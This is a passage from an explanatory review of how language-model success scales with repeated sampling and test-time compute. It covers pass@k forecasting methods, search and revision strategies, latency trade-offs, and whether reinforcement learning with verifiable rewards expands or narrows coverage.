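| 1 | 50% | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 44% | 7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 22% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 11% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 6% | practically 0 |

The Beta set and the uniform-difficulty set have the same coverage with one sample per problem but very different coverage with 100.

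The Beta example also shows how much a run of failures should lower expectations. The model has a 23% chance of solving a random problem from this set on the first try. After 100 failed attempts, its chance on the next try is about 0.3%, because the problems still unsolved after many attempts are mostly the hard ones. Another 100 attempts would have only about a 19% chance of producing a correct answer.

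Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this kind of spread appears because people design benchmarks to contain a range of difficulties, and because researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern. Nothing about language models guarantees it. The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the set of problems. Someone with a single problem to solve can't use the benchmark's curve to work out how much further attempts would help, because that depends on the p of that problem.

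### What breaks the law

A problem with p exactly zero is never solved, however many samples are drawn. If a fraction z of the problems has p = 0, coverage can't exceed 1 − z, whereas the exponentiated power law always approaches 100%. The theorems don't cover this case because they model success rates with a smooth density, which can't put a positive fraction of the problems at exactly zero.

The test setup can limit coverage, as can the model itself. The faulty answer key for the horse-racing problem limited Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 127 of 128 GSM8K problems, or 99.2%. On MiniF2F, any theorem whose proof exceeded the 200-token limit had a success rate of zero. This may be one reason the formula fits badly there, although Brown and colleagues don't explain the poor fit. Their CodeContests runs, like the Codex ones, excluded the least likely tokens, which may have made some correct programs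 impossible to sample.

The failure rate can also fall faster than a power law when a set has no very hard problems. If the lowest success rate is 0.05, the failure rate after k samples is at most 0.95^k, which eventually falls faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain why failures fell faster than a power law in repeated attempts to get harmful answers from Llama 3 8B. Every prompt produced a harmful answer within the sampling budget.

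On any finite benchmark where every problem has a nonzero chance of being solved, the failure rate eventually stops following a power law, because the hardest problem accounts for nearly all the remaining failures. Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K is an extreme case. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, analysed the 127 problems in Brown and colleagues' public data, which evidently leave out the one with the wrong answer key. The model solved 126 of them in more than 20% of attempts and the remaining one in 13 of 10,000. After a few dozen attempts, the failure curve is just the exponential curve of that one problem.

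We can't tell from a finite number of samples whether coverage has a ceiling. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at each of 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. If its chance of success per attempt is zero on all 87, coverage will never pass 38%. But Singh and Singh also consider a common statistical correction that adds half a success to each problem's count, which puts the chance at about 0.00005 for these problems. At 1,000 attempts, the estimated failure rate is similar either way, at 71% with zeros and 68% with the correction. At a million attempts, estimated coverage is 38% with zeros and nearly 100% with the correction. A million attempts is realistic, since the developers of AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, drew that many samples per problem.

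### Predicting coverage from fewer samples

The obvious way to forecast is to measure coverage for small k, fit a curve, and extend it. Schaeffer and colleagues propose estimating the spread of success rates instead. Their distributional estimator has three steps:

1. Count the successes on each problem and estimate its p.
2. Fit a flexible distribution to these estimates. With n samples per problem, a problem with no successes goes into a bin for all values of p between 0 and 1/n, and the fitted distribution has to put the right share of problems in that bin.
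3. Compute coverage for any k from the fitted distribution, or read off the exponent b.

With binning, the method can use problems that the model never solved, and it doesn't have to assume that p is zero for them. The distribution also needs an adjustable upper limit, because a weak model's highest success rate on any problem may be only 0.01 or 0.1.

Schaeffer and colleagues report that their estimator has about a tenth of the relative error of ordinary curve fitting, or equivalently needs two to four orders of magnitude less computation for the same accuracy. They measured this on synthetic data: they generated successes and failures from a known power law, gave both methods small subsets, and compared how well each recovered the true exponent b. With real data, they checked only that the two methods roughly agree when given all the samples. The claimed saving therefore applies to estimating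 an exponent when a power law is known to hold, which is easier than predicting the coverage of a real model.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) ran that harder test in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The team, which overlaps with Schaeffer's, criticizes the earlier estimator because its bins distort the fit and put too much weight on very hard problems, making the predicted coverage too low for large k. Curve fitting is flawed because ordinary regression assumes independent, equally noisy data points, whereas the coverage estimates for different k come from the same samples and vary in noise. The curve at small k may also be dominated by a group of problems that soon has little effect as k grows.

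Their replacement skips the estimate of p for each problem. It assumes that success rates follow a Beta distribution and finds the one that makes the observed counts of successes and failures most likely. This is called a beta-binomial fit. A problem with no successes in ten attempts then counts as weak evidence of difficulty, and one with none in 1,000 as strong evidence. The fitted parameters α and β give the forecast

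failure after k attempts = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard combination of gamma functions.

Kazdan and colleagues also divide their samples unevenly among problems. They always give the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Coverage after 1,000 attempts is almost the same whether an easy problem has p = 0.25 or 0.75, but it differs greatly between p = 0.01 and p = 0.0001. In simulations, uneven sampling helped most when a set had one very hard problem among many easy ones. On the real data, they had difficulty separating its benefit from that of the new fit.

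The researchers tested the forecasting methods on existing collections of 10,000 attempts per problem from MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They hid most of the attempts, forecast coverage for k between 10 and 1,000 from a much smaller budget, and compared the forecasts with the full data. Their own method was the most accurate across models and datasets. Curve fitting was the least accurate and often predicted coverage above 100%.

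However, the comparison is unfair to Brown and colleagues' exponentiated power law. The regression, as Kazdan and colleagues write it, fits a straight line to log(coverage) against log(k), and a rising straight line eventually passes 100% coverage, which the exponentiated power law never does. Their result is good evidence that the beta-binomial fit forecasts better than that regression and the binned estimator, but it doesn't show how well the exponentiated power law would have forecast.

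### How much a small sample can reveal

No statistical method can always predict coverage at larger sample counts from a few attempts per problem, because different sets of problems can produce the same data. Suppose that in one set, every problem has a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt, while in another, half the problems are always solved and half never are. With one attempt per problem, both sets give a success rate of about 50%, and adding more problems doesn't help tell them apart. With two attempts, coverage rises to about 75% in the first set but stays at 50% in the second.

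Singh and Singh prove a general version of this. With n samples per problem, the counts determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. Coverage after k attempts depends on the averages up to p^k, so when k is larger than n, the data usually fit a range of coverage values, and testing more problems can't reduce that range to a single value. In their example, success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 give the same results with 64 samples per problem as success rates limited to a finite list of values. As k grows, however, the failure rate falls as 1/(k + 1) for the even spread and eventually falls exponentially for the list.

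To see how wide the range is in practice, they used the success rates in Brown and colleagues' data. For each set of rates, they calculated what an evaluator would see with 16 or 64 samples per problem and an unlimited supply of similar problems. They then found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 compatible with those results.

| Model and task | Failure at k = 1,000 from the full data | Possible range from 16 samples | Possible range from 64 samples |
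|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 samples per problem, the smaller Llama model's coverage on MATH after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 83% to 99.9%. With 64 samples, the range is very narrow on all four sets, even though 1,000 is about 16 times as many. But these ranges assume an unlimited supply of problems. A real benchmark has a hundred or so, and chance variation in which problems it contains adds uncertainty that the table doesn't include.

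Singh and Singh then tried a beta-binomial forecast, also from the idealized results with 64 samples. They compared it with failure rates calculated using the half-success correction.

| Model and task | Estimated failure at k = 1,000 | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.001% |
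| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CodeContests | 68.1% | 72.3% |

These forecasts of coverage are decent, with errors of about four percentage points at most. But the GSM8K forecast of the failure rate is too low by a factor of about 200, because a smooth Beta curve fitted to 126 easy problems doesn't account for a single very hard one.

Tests on real data therefore support forecasts over one or two orders of magnitude, up to about 1,000 attempts. They all reuse the same few collections of samples from 2024, which stop at 10,000 attempts per problem. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure success rates below one in 10,000, and that AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts. Their method also assumes that attempts at a problem are independent and have the same probability of success, p, so it doesn't cover systems that learn from earlier failures or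 repair their code after seeing test results.

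## Experiments that vary question difficulty, search method and model size

Someone with a fixed amount of computation for a question can use it to draw more samples, search step by step for a good solution, ask the model to revise its answers, or run a larger model once. Snell and colleagues compared these options on 500 MATH test questions with Google's PaLM 2-S*.

The researchers first sorted the questions by how hard they were for this model. They drew 2,048 samples per question to estimate p, then divided the questions into five equal groups, from the highest success rates (group 1) to the lowest (group 5). These groups were a better guide to which methods would help than the difficulty levels people had assigned to the MATH questions.

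### Searching with a step-scoring model

The search methods rely on a reward model that scores a partial solution after each step. Snell and colleagues first trained one on public human ratings of solution steps, but even Best-of-N easily found wrong answers that the reward model scored highly. They suspect this happened because the rated solutions came from GPT-4 and differed from PaLM 2's.

Their replacement needed no human ratings. They sampled 16 solutions to each training question, had PaLM 2 continue 16 times from every step, and counted how many continuations reached the known answer. If four of the 16 did, they trained the reward model to score that step 0.25. The score therefore estimates the chance that PaLM 2 will finish correctly from that point.

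The researchers used this reward model in three ways:

- **Best-of-N weighted selection** samples N complete solutions, adds up the scores of those with the same final answer, and returns the answer with the highest total. Three solutions that end in 12 and score 0.4 each beat a single solution that ends in 15 and scores 0.9.
- **Beam search** applies the scores while the model is still writing. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the model writes 16 first steps, the software keeps the four with the highest scores, and the model continues each of them in four ways. This repeats until the solutions are complete, and weighted selection then picks the answer.
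- **Lookahead search** is beam search with a preview. Before the reward model scores a step, PaLM 2 writes up to k further steps, and the score at the end of the preview decides whether to keep the original step. This costs k + 1 times as much.

With few samples, beam search was clearly better than Best-of-N. As the number of samples grew toward 256, this advantage shrank, and Best-of-N was often better. Lookahead search was generally the worst of the three when all used the same amount of compute.

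In difficulty groups 1 and 2, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while Best-of-N didn't. In groups 3 and 4, beam search was consistently better than Best-of-N. In group 5, no method made much progress.

Snell and colleagues attribute the decline on easy questions to flaws in the reward model. PaLM 2 already solves many of these questions, so a more aggressive search can add little and is more likely to find solutions that the reward model overrates. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder questions, correct solutions are rarer, so the reward model's guidance helps more than its flaws hurt. In group 5, PaLM 2 rarely produces anything useful for the reward model to select.

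Since the best method depends on difficulty, the researchers also chose a method for each difficulty group, using half of the questions to choose and the other half to test. With 16 samples per question, this was nearly as accurate as Best-of-N with 64.

The fourfold saving excludes the compute needed to estimate each question's difficulty. The original sorting also needs the answer key. Snell and colleagues tried a version without it, which sorts questions by their average reward-model score, and got similar results, except that some of the gain disappeared at larger budgets. But this version still uses 2,048 samples per question, which brings the "16-sample" method to 2,064 samples, about 32 times as many as the Best-of-N run it replaces. The researchers acknowledge that this would be a problem in practice and suggest training a model to predict difficulty from the question alone. Until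 someone can predict difficulty with little compute, the fourfold saving is an estimate of how much knowing the difficulty would help.

### Revising earlier answers

A model that samples answers independently can't use its earlier mistakes to improve later answers. To test an alternative, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They chose the last wrong answer in each sequence to resemble the right one, so that the model would learn to correct mistakes instead of starting again.

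The resulting model wrote chains of up to 64 answers, with the latest four attempts in its context each time. Accuracy gradually rose along the chain, but the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, probably because the earlier attempts in its training examples were always wrong. The researchers therefore used a reward model or a vote to choose an answer from the whole chain.

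A chain of N revisions was slightly more accurate than N independent samples from the same fine-tuned model. A single long chain worked best on easy questions, and several chains worked best on harder ones. This makes sense if revision mostly fixes an approach that is nearly right, whereas a new sample may take a different approach. When the number of chains was chosen by question difficulty, 64 samples gave better results than 256 independent ones, again not counting the compute used to estimate difficulty.

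These results are weaker evidence about what ordinary language models gain from extra computation than people often claim. In the search experiments, the model that wrote the solutions was unmodified, but the reward model had learned from MATH questions with known answers. In the revision experiments, both models were specially trained. The results were also sensitive to how the revision model was trained. When the researchers trained it further with a simple form of reinforcement learning, additional revisions substantially reduced its accuracy.

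Newer models can do more of this without special training. In *SETS*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers, prompted the same model to check each one and correct those it rejected, and then took a majority vote. They report accuracy gains of up to 10.9% over simpler methods on planning, reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, using models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

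### Many samples from a small model or one from a large model

A larger model costs more to train as well as to run. Snell and colleagues took both costs into account when they compared PaLM 2-S* with a model about 14 times larger. They used the usual approximations of six arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token and two for each generated token. A model M times larger, trained on the same amount of data, multiplies both costs by M. With the same total, the small model can multiply its computation per question by

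M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it was trained on. For M = 14, this gives:

| Generated tokens per training token (R) | Computation available to the small model per question |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times its single-answer cost |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

When R is small, the developer can divide the large amount of compute saved on training among few answers, so each answer gets a lot of extra compute. Each answer gets little when R is large, as Snell and colleagues expect for many widely used products.

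On easy and medium questions, the small model with extra computation generally beat the large one, especially when R was low. On the hardest questions, the large model was usually better, and its advantage extended to more questions as R rose.

The comparison favors the small model in several ways. The large model gave one answer by greedy decoding, without repeated sampling or a reward model. The small model's method depended on difficulty groups that came from the answer key. The budget also counts only generated tokens, which leaves out the computation used by the reward model, a fine-tuned PaLM 2-S*. Scoring a solution with a model of the same size takes about as much computation as generating it, so including the scoring would roughly double the computation counted for sampling.

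Wu and colleagues asked which combination of model size and sampling method gives the fewest errors for a given amount of computation, counting only the computation used to answer questions. For Pythia models on GSM8K, small models with many samples did best when little computation was allowed. As the allowance grew, their accuracy leveled off and larger models overtook them.

They explain the leveling off with a theorem about majority voting. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whichever final answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 35% of the time, thirteen samples have a 99% chance of including the right answer, but with enough samples the vote is almost certain to be wrong. Weighting votes by reward-model scores can change which answer wins, but accuracy still levels off.

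Their formula for the best model size suggests that larger budgets should go mostly to larger models:

log₁₀(computation) = 1.19 × log₁₀(parameters) + 2.03

By this formula, the best use of a budget ten times larger is a model about seven times larger, generating only about 1.4 times as many tokens. Wu and colleagues emphasize how well small models do, which held at the budgets they considered realistic, but under the formula, keeping a small model and simply sampling more isn't the best way to use a larger budget.

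Wu and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llemma and introduced a search method called REBASE. Beam search discards low-scoring steps and continues the others equally, whereas REBASE divides the continuations among all partial solutions according to their scores. For example, if two partial solutions score 0.9 and 0.5 and there are 16 continuations, one setting gives 14 to the first and two to the second.

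| Model and method | Samples | Computation (10¹⁴ operations) | Accuracy on 500 MATH questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B, independent samples | 256 | 10.0 | 45.5% |
| Llemma-7B, REBASE | 32 | 1.48 | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B, independent samples | 64 | 12.1 | 46.7% |
| Llemma-34B, REBASE | 32 | 7.08 | 49.2% |

REBASE did slightly better than 256 independent samples while using about a seventh as much computation. Its advantage was largest on the harder MATH questions, which agrees with Snell and colleagues' results for beam search. Unlike beam search, it did about as well as independent sampling on easy questions.

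Wu and colleagues also report that Llemma-7B needs about half as much computation as Llemma-34B for similar accuracy. But a 34-billion-parameter reward model scored every solution in both cases, and the figures in the table seem to leave out the computation this took, since the computation listed per independent sample rises in proportion to the size of the model that writes the solutions. At half the computation, the small model writes about 2.4 solutions for each one from the large model. If scoring a solution takes as much computation as writing it with a 34-billion-parameter model, the small model would need about 1.5 times as much computation in total as the large one. The comparison between REBASE and independent sampling is more robust, since the reward model has far fewer solutions to score with REBASE.

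Developers can also choose how much data to train on, which Snell and colleagues kept fixed. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers training and repeated sampling together. It favors overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than would be best for the training budget alone. Evidence about current models is still limited. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons between cheap models with extra computation and stronger models answering once covered only narrow settings.

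### More samples or longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought before they answer. Extra computation can go towards a longer chain or more samples, and studies disagree about which is better for the same number of tokens.

*L1* (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning to control the length of its reasoning. Longer reasoning was almost always more accurate than a majority vote over several shorter attempts. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) used prompts such as "Wait" to make existing models continue reasoning, and found the opposite. With 16,000 tokens, independent chains were about 22% more accurate than one extended chain. These results are compatible, because a model trained to use additional tokens may benefit from them more than a model made to continue when it was ready to answer.

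Making a single chain of reasoning longer can also stop helping. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, gained nothing when the budget for a single chain rose above 32,000 tokens. A version trained to combine several parallel chains continued to improve.

Some tasks favor one long chain of thought over many short ones because each step depends on the one before. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma 3 models had to carry out long sequences of simple operations. Voting over short answers helped a little, but much less than a chain of thought with the same number of tokens. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows that on some problems about whether points in a network are connected, one long chain can do as well as exponentially many short ones. In a simplified case, a short chain that ends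 20 two-way forks before the destination and has to guess the right branch at each has a success rate of about one in a million, while a chain that is 20 steps longer may not have to guess at all.

The same trade-off applies to revision. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent answers with chains of up to eight successive answers, using Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 models. Independent answers did better on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

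The researchers tested three explanations:

1. Independent sampling had the benefit of a vote or a scorer. Applying the same selection to the chains narrowed the gap in some cases but didn't close it.
2. Earlier answers make the prompt longer. Adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated code to the prompt had no clear effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 63.2% of the programming problems instead of 62.2%.
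3. Seeing an earlier answer discourages new ideas. Answers in a chain were more alike than independent ones, and models sometimes copied the previous answer exactly. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B gave 147 twice in a row with nearly the same argument, although the right answer was 735.

Gu and colleagues conclude that lack of exploration is a main cause. However, they matched the methods by number of answers, and the models reasoned much less when they could see earlier attempts. Independent sampling therefore used more computation per answer, which may account for part of its advantage. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that successive refinement beats independent sampling with GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 when computation is matched. Its main comparison isn't quite equal either, because it uses a confidence-weighted vote to combine the answers in a chain but an ordinary majority vote for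 independent samples.

Broader studies haven't found one method that is always best. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, and the best method depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the value of parallel sampling from leading models also depended strongly on the task and the budget. Raising the budget above what published evaluations typically use improved results meaningfully on FrontierMath and cybersecurity tasks, but much less on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. Gains in mathematics therefore may not carry over to advice.

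### Comparisons at equal waiting time

Two methods that generate the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time, because a computer can write several answers at once but has to write each chain one token after another. To add a token to a single answer, the processor loads the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Once the parameters are loaded, it can add a token to each of several answers in almost the same time as it takes to add one.

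*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with voting among answers generated in parallel, measuring both tokens and time. To reach about 83% on MATH questions, the reasoning model s1.1-32B needed roughly nine times as many tokens with voting as with longer reasoning. But generating answers in parallel produced tokens 16 times faster, so voting reached that accuracy 1.6 times faster. Increasing the number of answers from one to 16 raised accuracy by nearly 10% with almost no extra delay, while increasing it further to 64 added little. With QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, voting reached 80.1% in 30 seconds, and longer reasoning took 1.4 times as long to reach the same accuracy.

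Using more processors doesn't speed up a single chain nearly as much. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, LV and colleagues, 2025) found that a 14-billion-parameter model ran only 1.7 times faster on average when divided among four processors, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model ran slower. Independent answers can run on separate processors without exchanging data at every token.

Generating answers in parallel adds little delay only while the hardware has spare capacity. Wang and colleagues' result applies to small batches, such as one person using a model on her own machine. In *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026), 256 simultaneous reasoning chains filled the memory that stores the text so far and made the delay about three times longer. A company whose processors are already full of requests from many users would have to delay some requests or buy more hardware.

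Voting also has to wait for slow chains. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) points out that the delay is at least that of one complete solution, however many run in parallel. But *Parallel-Probe* (2026) found that the majority answer usually settles long before the longest chain ends, so software could often stop early. Shorter reasoning also reduces the delay. *DLER* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason briefly and sampled it repeatedly on AIME 2024. A model that reasoned longer needed up to five times as long to match its accuracy. The measure was pass@k, however, so a user without an answer key would benefit less.

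*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measured time on coding problems, where example tests can help choose an answer. It compared two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B of the same size and architecture, one trained to reason at length and the other to answer directly.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of eight direct attempts compared with one reasoning attempt | Time for the eight direct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | Within 0.2 percentage points | About 2.3 times shorter |
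| HumanEval+ | 1.3 points lower | 1.64 times longer |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.3 points higher | Similar |

MBPP+ and HumanEval+ both consist of short Python exercises, yet the faster method on one was the slower method on the other.

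## Coverage before and after post-training

Post-training can raise a model's success rate on some problems and lower it on others. As a result, a model's first answer can improve even though it solves fewer problems when given hundreds of attempts at each. Researchers have argued since 2025 about how often this happens and whether training can also give a model answers it couldn't produce before. Since nearly every answer has some tiny probability, "couldn't produce" has to mean that the model didn't produce the answer within a stated number of samples.

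Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. One common algorithm, GRPO, has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, say eight.
2. A checker gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
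4. The software adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

With two right answers out of eight, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. For a problem with p = 0.02, all eight are wrong 85% of the time.

### A worked example

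Suppose a test has 100 problems, and training helps on the easier half but hurts on the harder half. These numbers are invented.

| Problems | p before | p after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 harder | 0.02 | 0.001 | 99% | 23% |
| All 100 (average) | 0.16 | 0.45 | 99.7% | 61% |

Accuracy on the first attempt nearly triples, but coverage after 256 attempts falls by almost 40 percentage points. The original model overtakes the trained one at seven attempts. The average coverage coefficient, 1/p, rises from about 27 to about 500, so the trained model is much worse by that measure.

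Training can lower p on the harder problems because the same parameters produce all the answers. Changes that help on easy problems may make the right approach to a hard one less likely, and the model rarely solves the hard problems, so it gets few updates that would reverse this.

### Base models compared with their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained using GRPO. They used six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, with k up to 128 on some and 1,024 on others. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, starting from instruction-tuned models.

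The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among the 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the original missed, but missed four that the original solved.

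Lucky guesses can inflate coverage in mathematics, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the original model had 25 such problems and gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The original model had sound solutions to five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the original model's lead came from guessing, and guessing can't explain the programming results.

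Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the original ones. They based this on perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each token. The original model had low perplexity on the trained model's solutions, but the test used only two AIME problems. Low perplexity also shows only that the original model predicts the tokens in these solutions well. It doesn't show that the model would ever write those particular solutions, since a 1,000-token text with a perplexity of 1.2 still has a probability of about 1 in 10^79.

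The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and measured it during training. The middle columns of the table show results on 821 competition problems excluded from that training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | pass@256 on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 percentage points and lowered pass@256 by less than one. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. Three of the six training algorithms compared finished very slightly above the original model at k = 256, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning must reduce coverage.

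By contrast, when DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by its much larger R1 model, the resulting model beat the original at every k tested. Post-training can therefore raise coverage a great deal when the new answers come from a stronger model.

### Why other studies disagree

Part of the dispute is only about k, the number of samples drawn. The post-trained model is normally the better choice for a user who will draw one or two samples, but the original model may be better for a user who has an exact checker and can draw 1,000.

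Whether the original model catches up with the trained one also depends on the metric. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* compares Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version, using both pass@k, which scores only the answer, and CoT-Pass@K, which also scores the reasoning. On pass@k, the original model caught up as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to k = 1,024. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

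The paper adds a theorem that GRPO favors sound reasoning on average even though it rewards only answers. The proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, and that the group of sampled responses contains both successes and failures. The theorem follows largely from these two assumptions, though neither is far-fetched. The experiment also relies on a judge model that later proved unreliable.

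The effect of training length is harder to assess. In ProRL, a 2025 project, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for much longer than usual. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that ProRL's coverage kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks but leveled off on others. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier projects had trained on a single domain and stopped before the models could explore. But Yue and colleagues' run lost coverage as training continued, so longer training alone can't explain ProRL's gains.

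*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a possible way to reconcile ProRL's gains on unfamiliar tasks with Yue and colleagues' losses in mathematics. Training on hard problems can make some of them solvable, but the model forgets how to solve some easier ones. On unfamiliar tasks the model forgets little, so coverage rises. In a domain where it has already had a lot of training, forgetting hides the gain.

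### Problems the original model never solved

The most direct test uses problems on which the original model has no recorded success. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes such a test on Manufactoria-HAS, a family of programming puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages on 742 training puzzles, it solved all 100. Given 12,800 failures, the original model's average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. That rate may not have been zero, but the trained model could solve puzzles that the original could not be expected to solve with any ordinary number of samples.

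On ordinary mathematics, the gains are smaller and come with losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the original model failed to solve in 256 attempts. A "non-trivial fraction" became solvable during training, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Some of the apparent gains may also be due to chance. If the original model has a 1/256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 37% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and it might well solve the problem in the next 256.

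In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they picked 20 training problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but the results varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500, while Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025.

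The five original models left 538 problems unsolved in total, and 226 of these became solvable after the full procedure. The number unsolved fell only to 350, which means the trained models also lost 38 problems. There are reasons to treat these figures with caution:

- The counts don't match the paper's percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, while the count is 86.
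- Some starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of AIME 2024 on its first attempt and only 15% of MATH500, yet the CoT-Pass@K researchers trusted this same model to judge solutions to such problems.

A limit on answer length or a problem with the answer format may have lowered the models' scores. If so, some of the improvement came from learning to work within the test setup.

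A model may learn to solve problems it always fails by practicing on other problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple steps the model can already do sometimes, and that these combine into solutions it almost never produced before. For example, if practice raises the success rate of each step from 50% to 90%, the success rate on a 20-step problem would rise from about one in a million to 12%.

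Some successes still have to occur during training. In the small artificial world of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that included a success with a new action. Above a threshold, the model learned the action and applied it to rules other than the ones it had succeeded on, while below it, training strengthened the model's old habits. For example, 2,000 problems with p = 0.001 and eight attempts at each would give about 16 groups with a success. Whether that is enough depends on the setup, and the paper's fitted threshold didn't carry over to lower learning rates or other model sizes.

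### Why lower pretraining loss need not mean better coverage

Reinforcement learning starts from the coverage that pretraining produced. Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving low probability to the text that comes next. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues explain that this can be misleading because cross-entropy and coverage depend differently on the ratio of a good answer's probability in the training data to its probability under the model. Cross-entropy depends on the average logarithm of this ratio, while coverage depends on how often the ratio is too large for the sampling budget.

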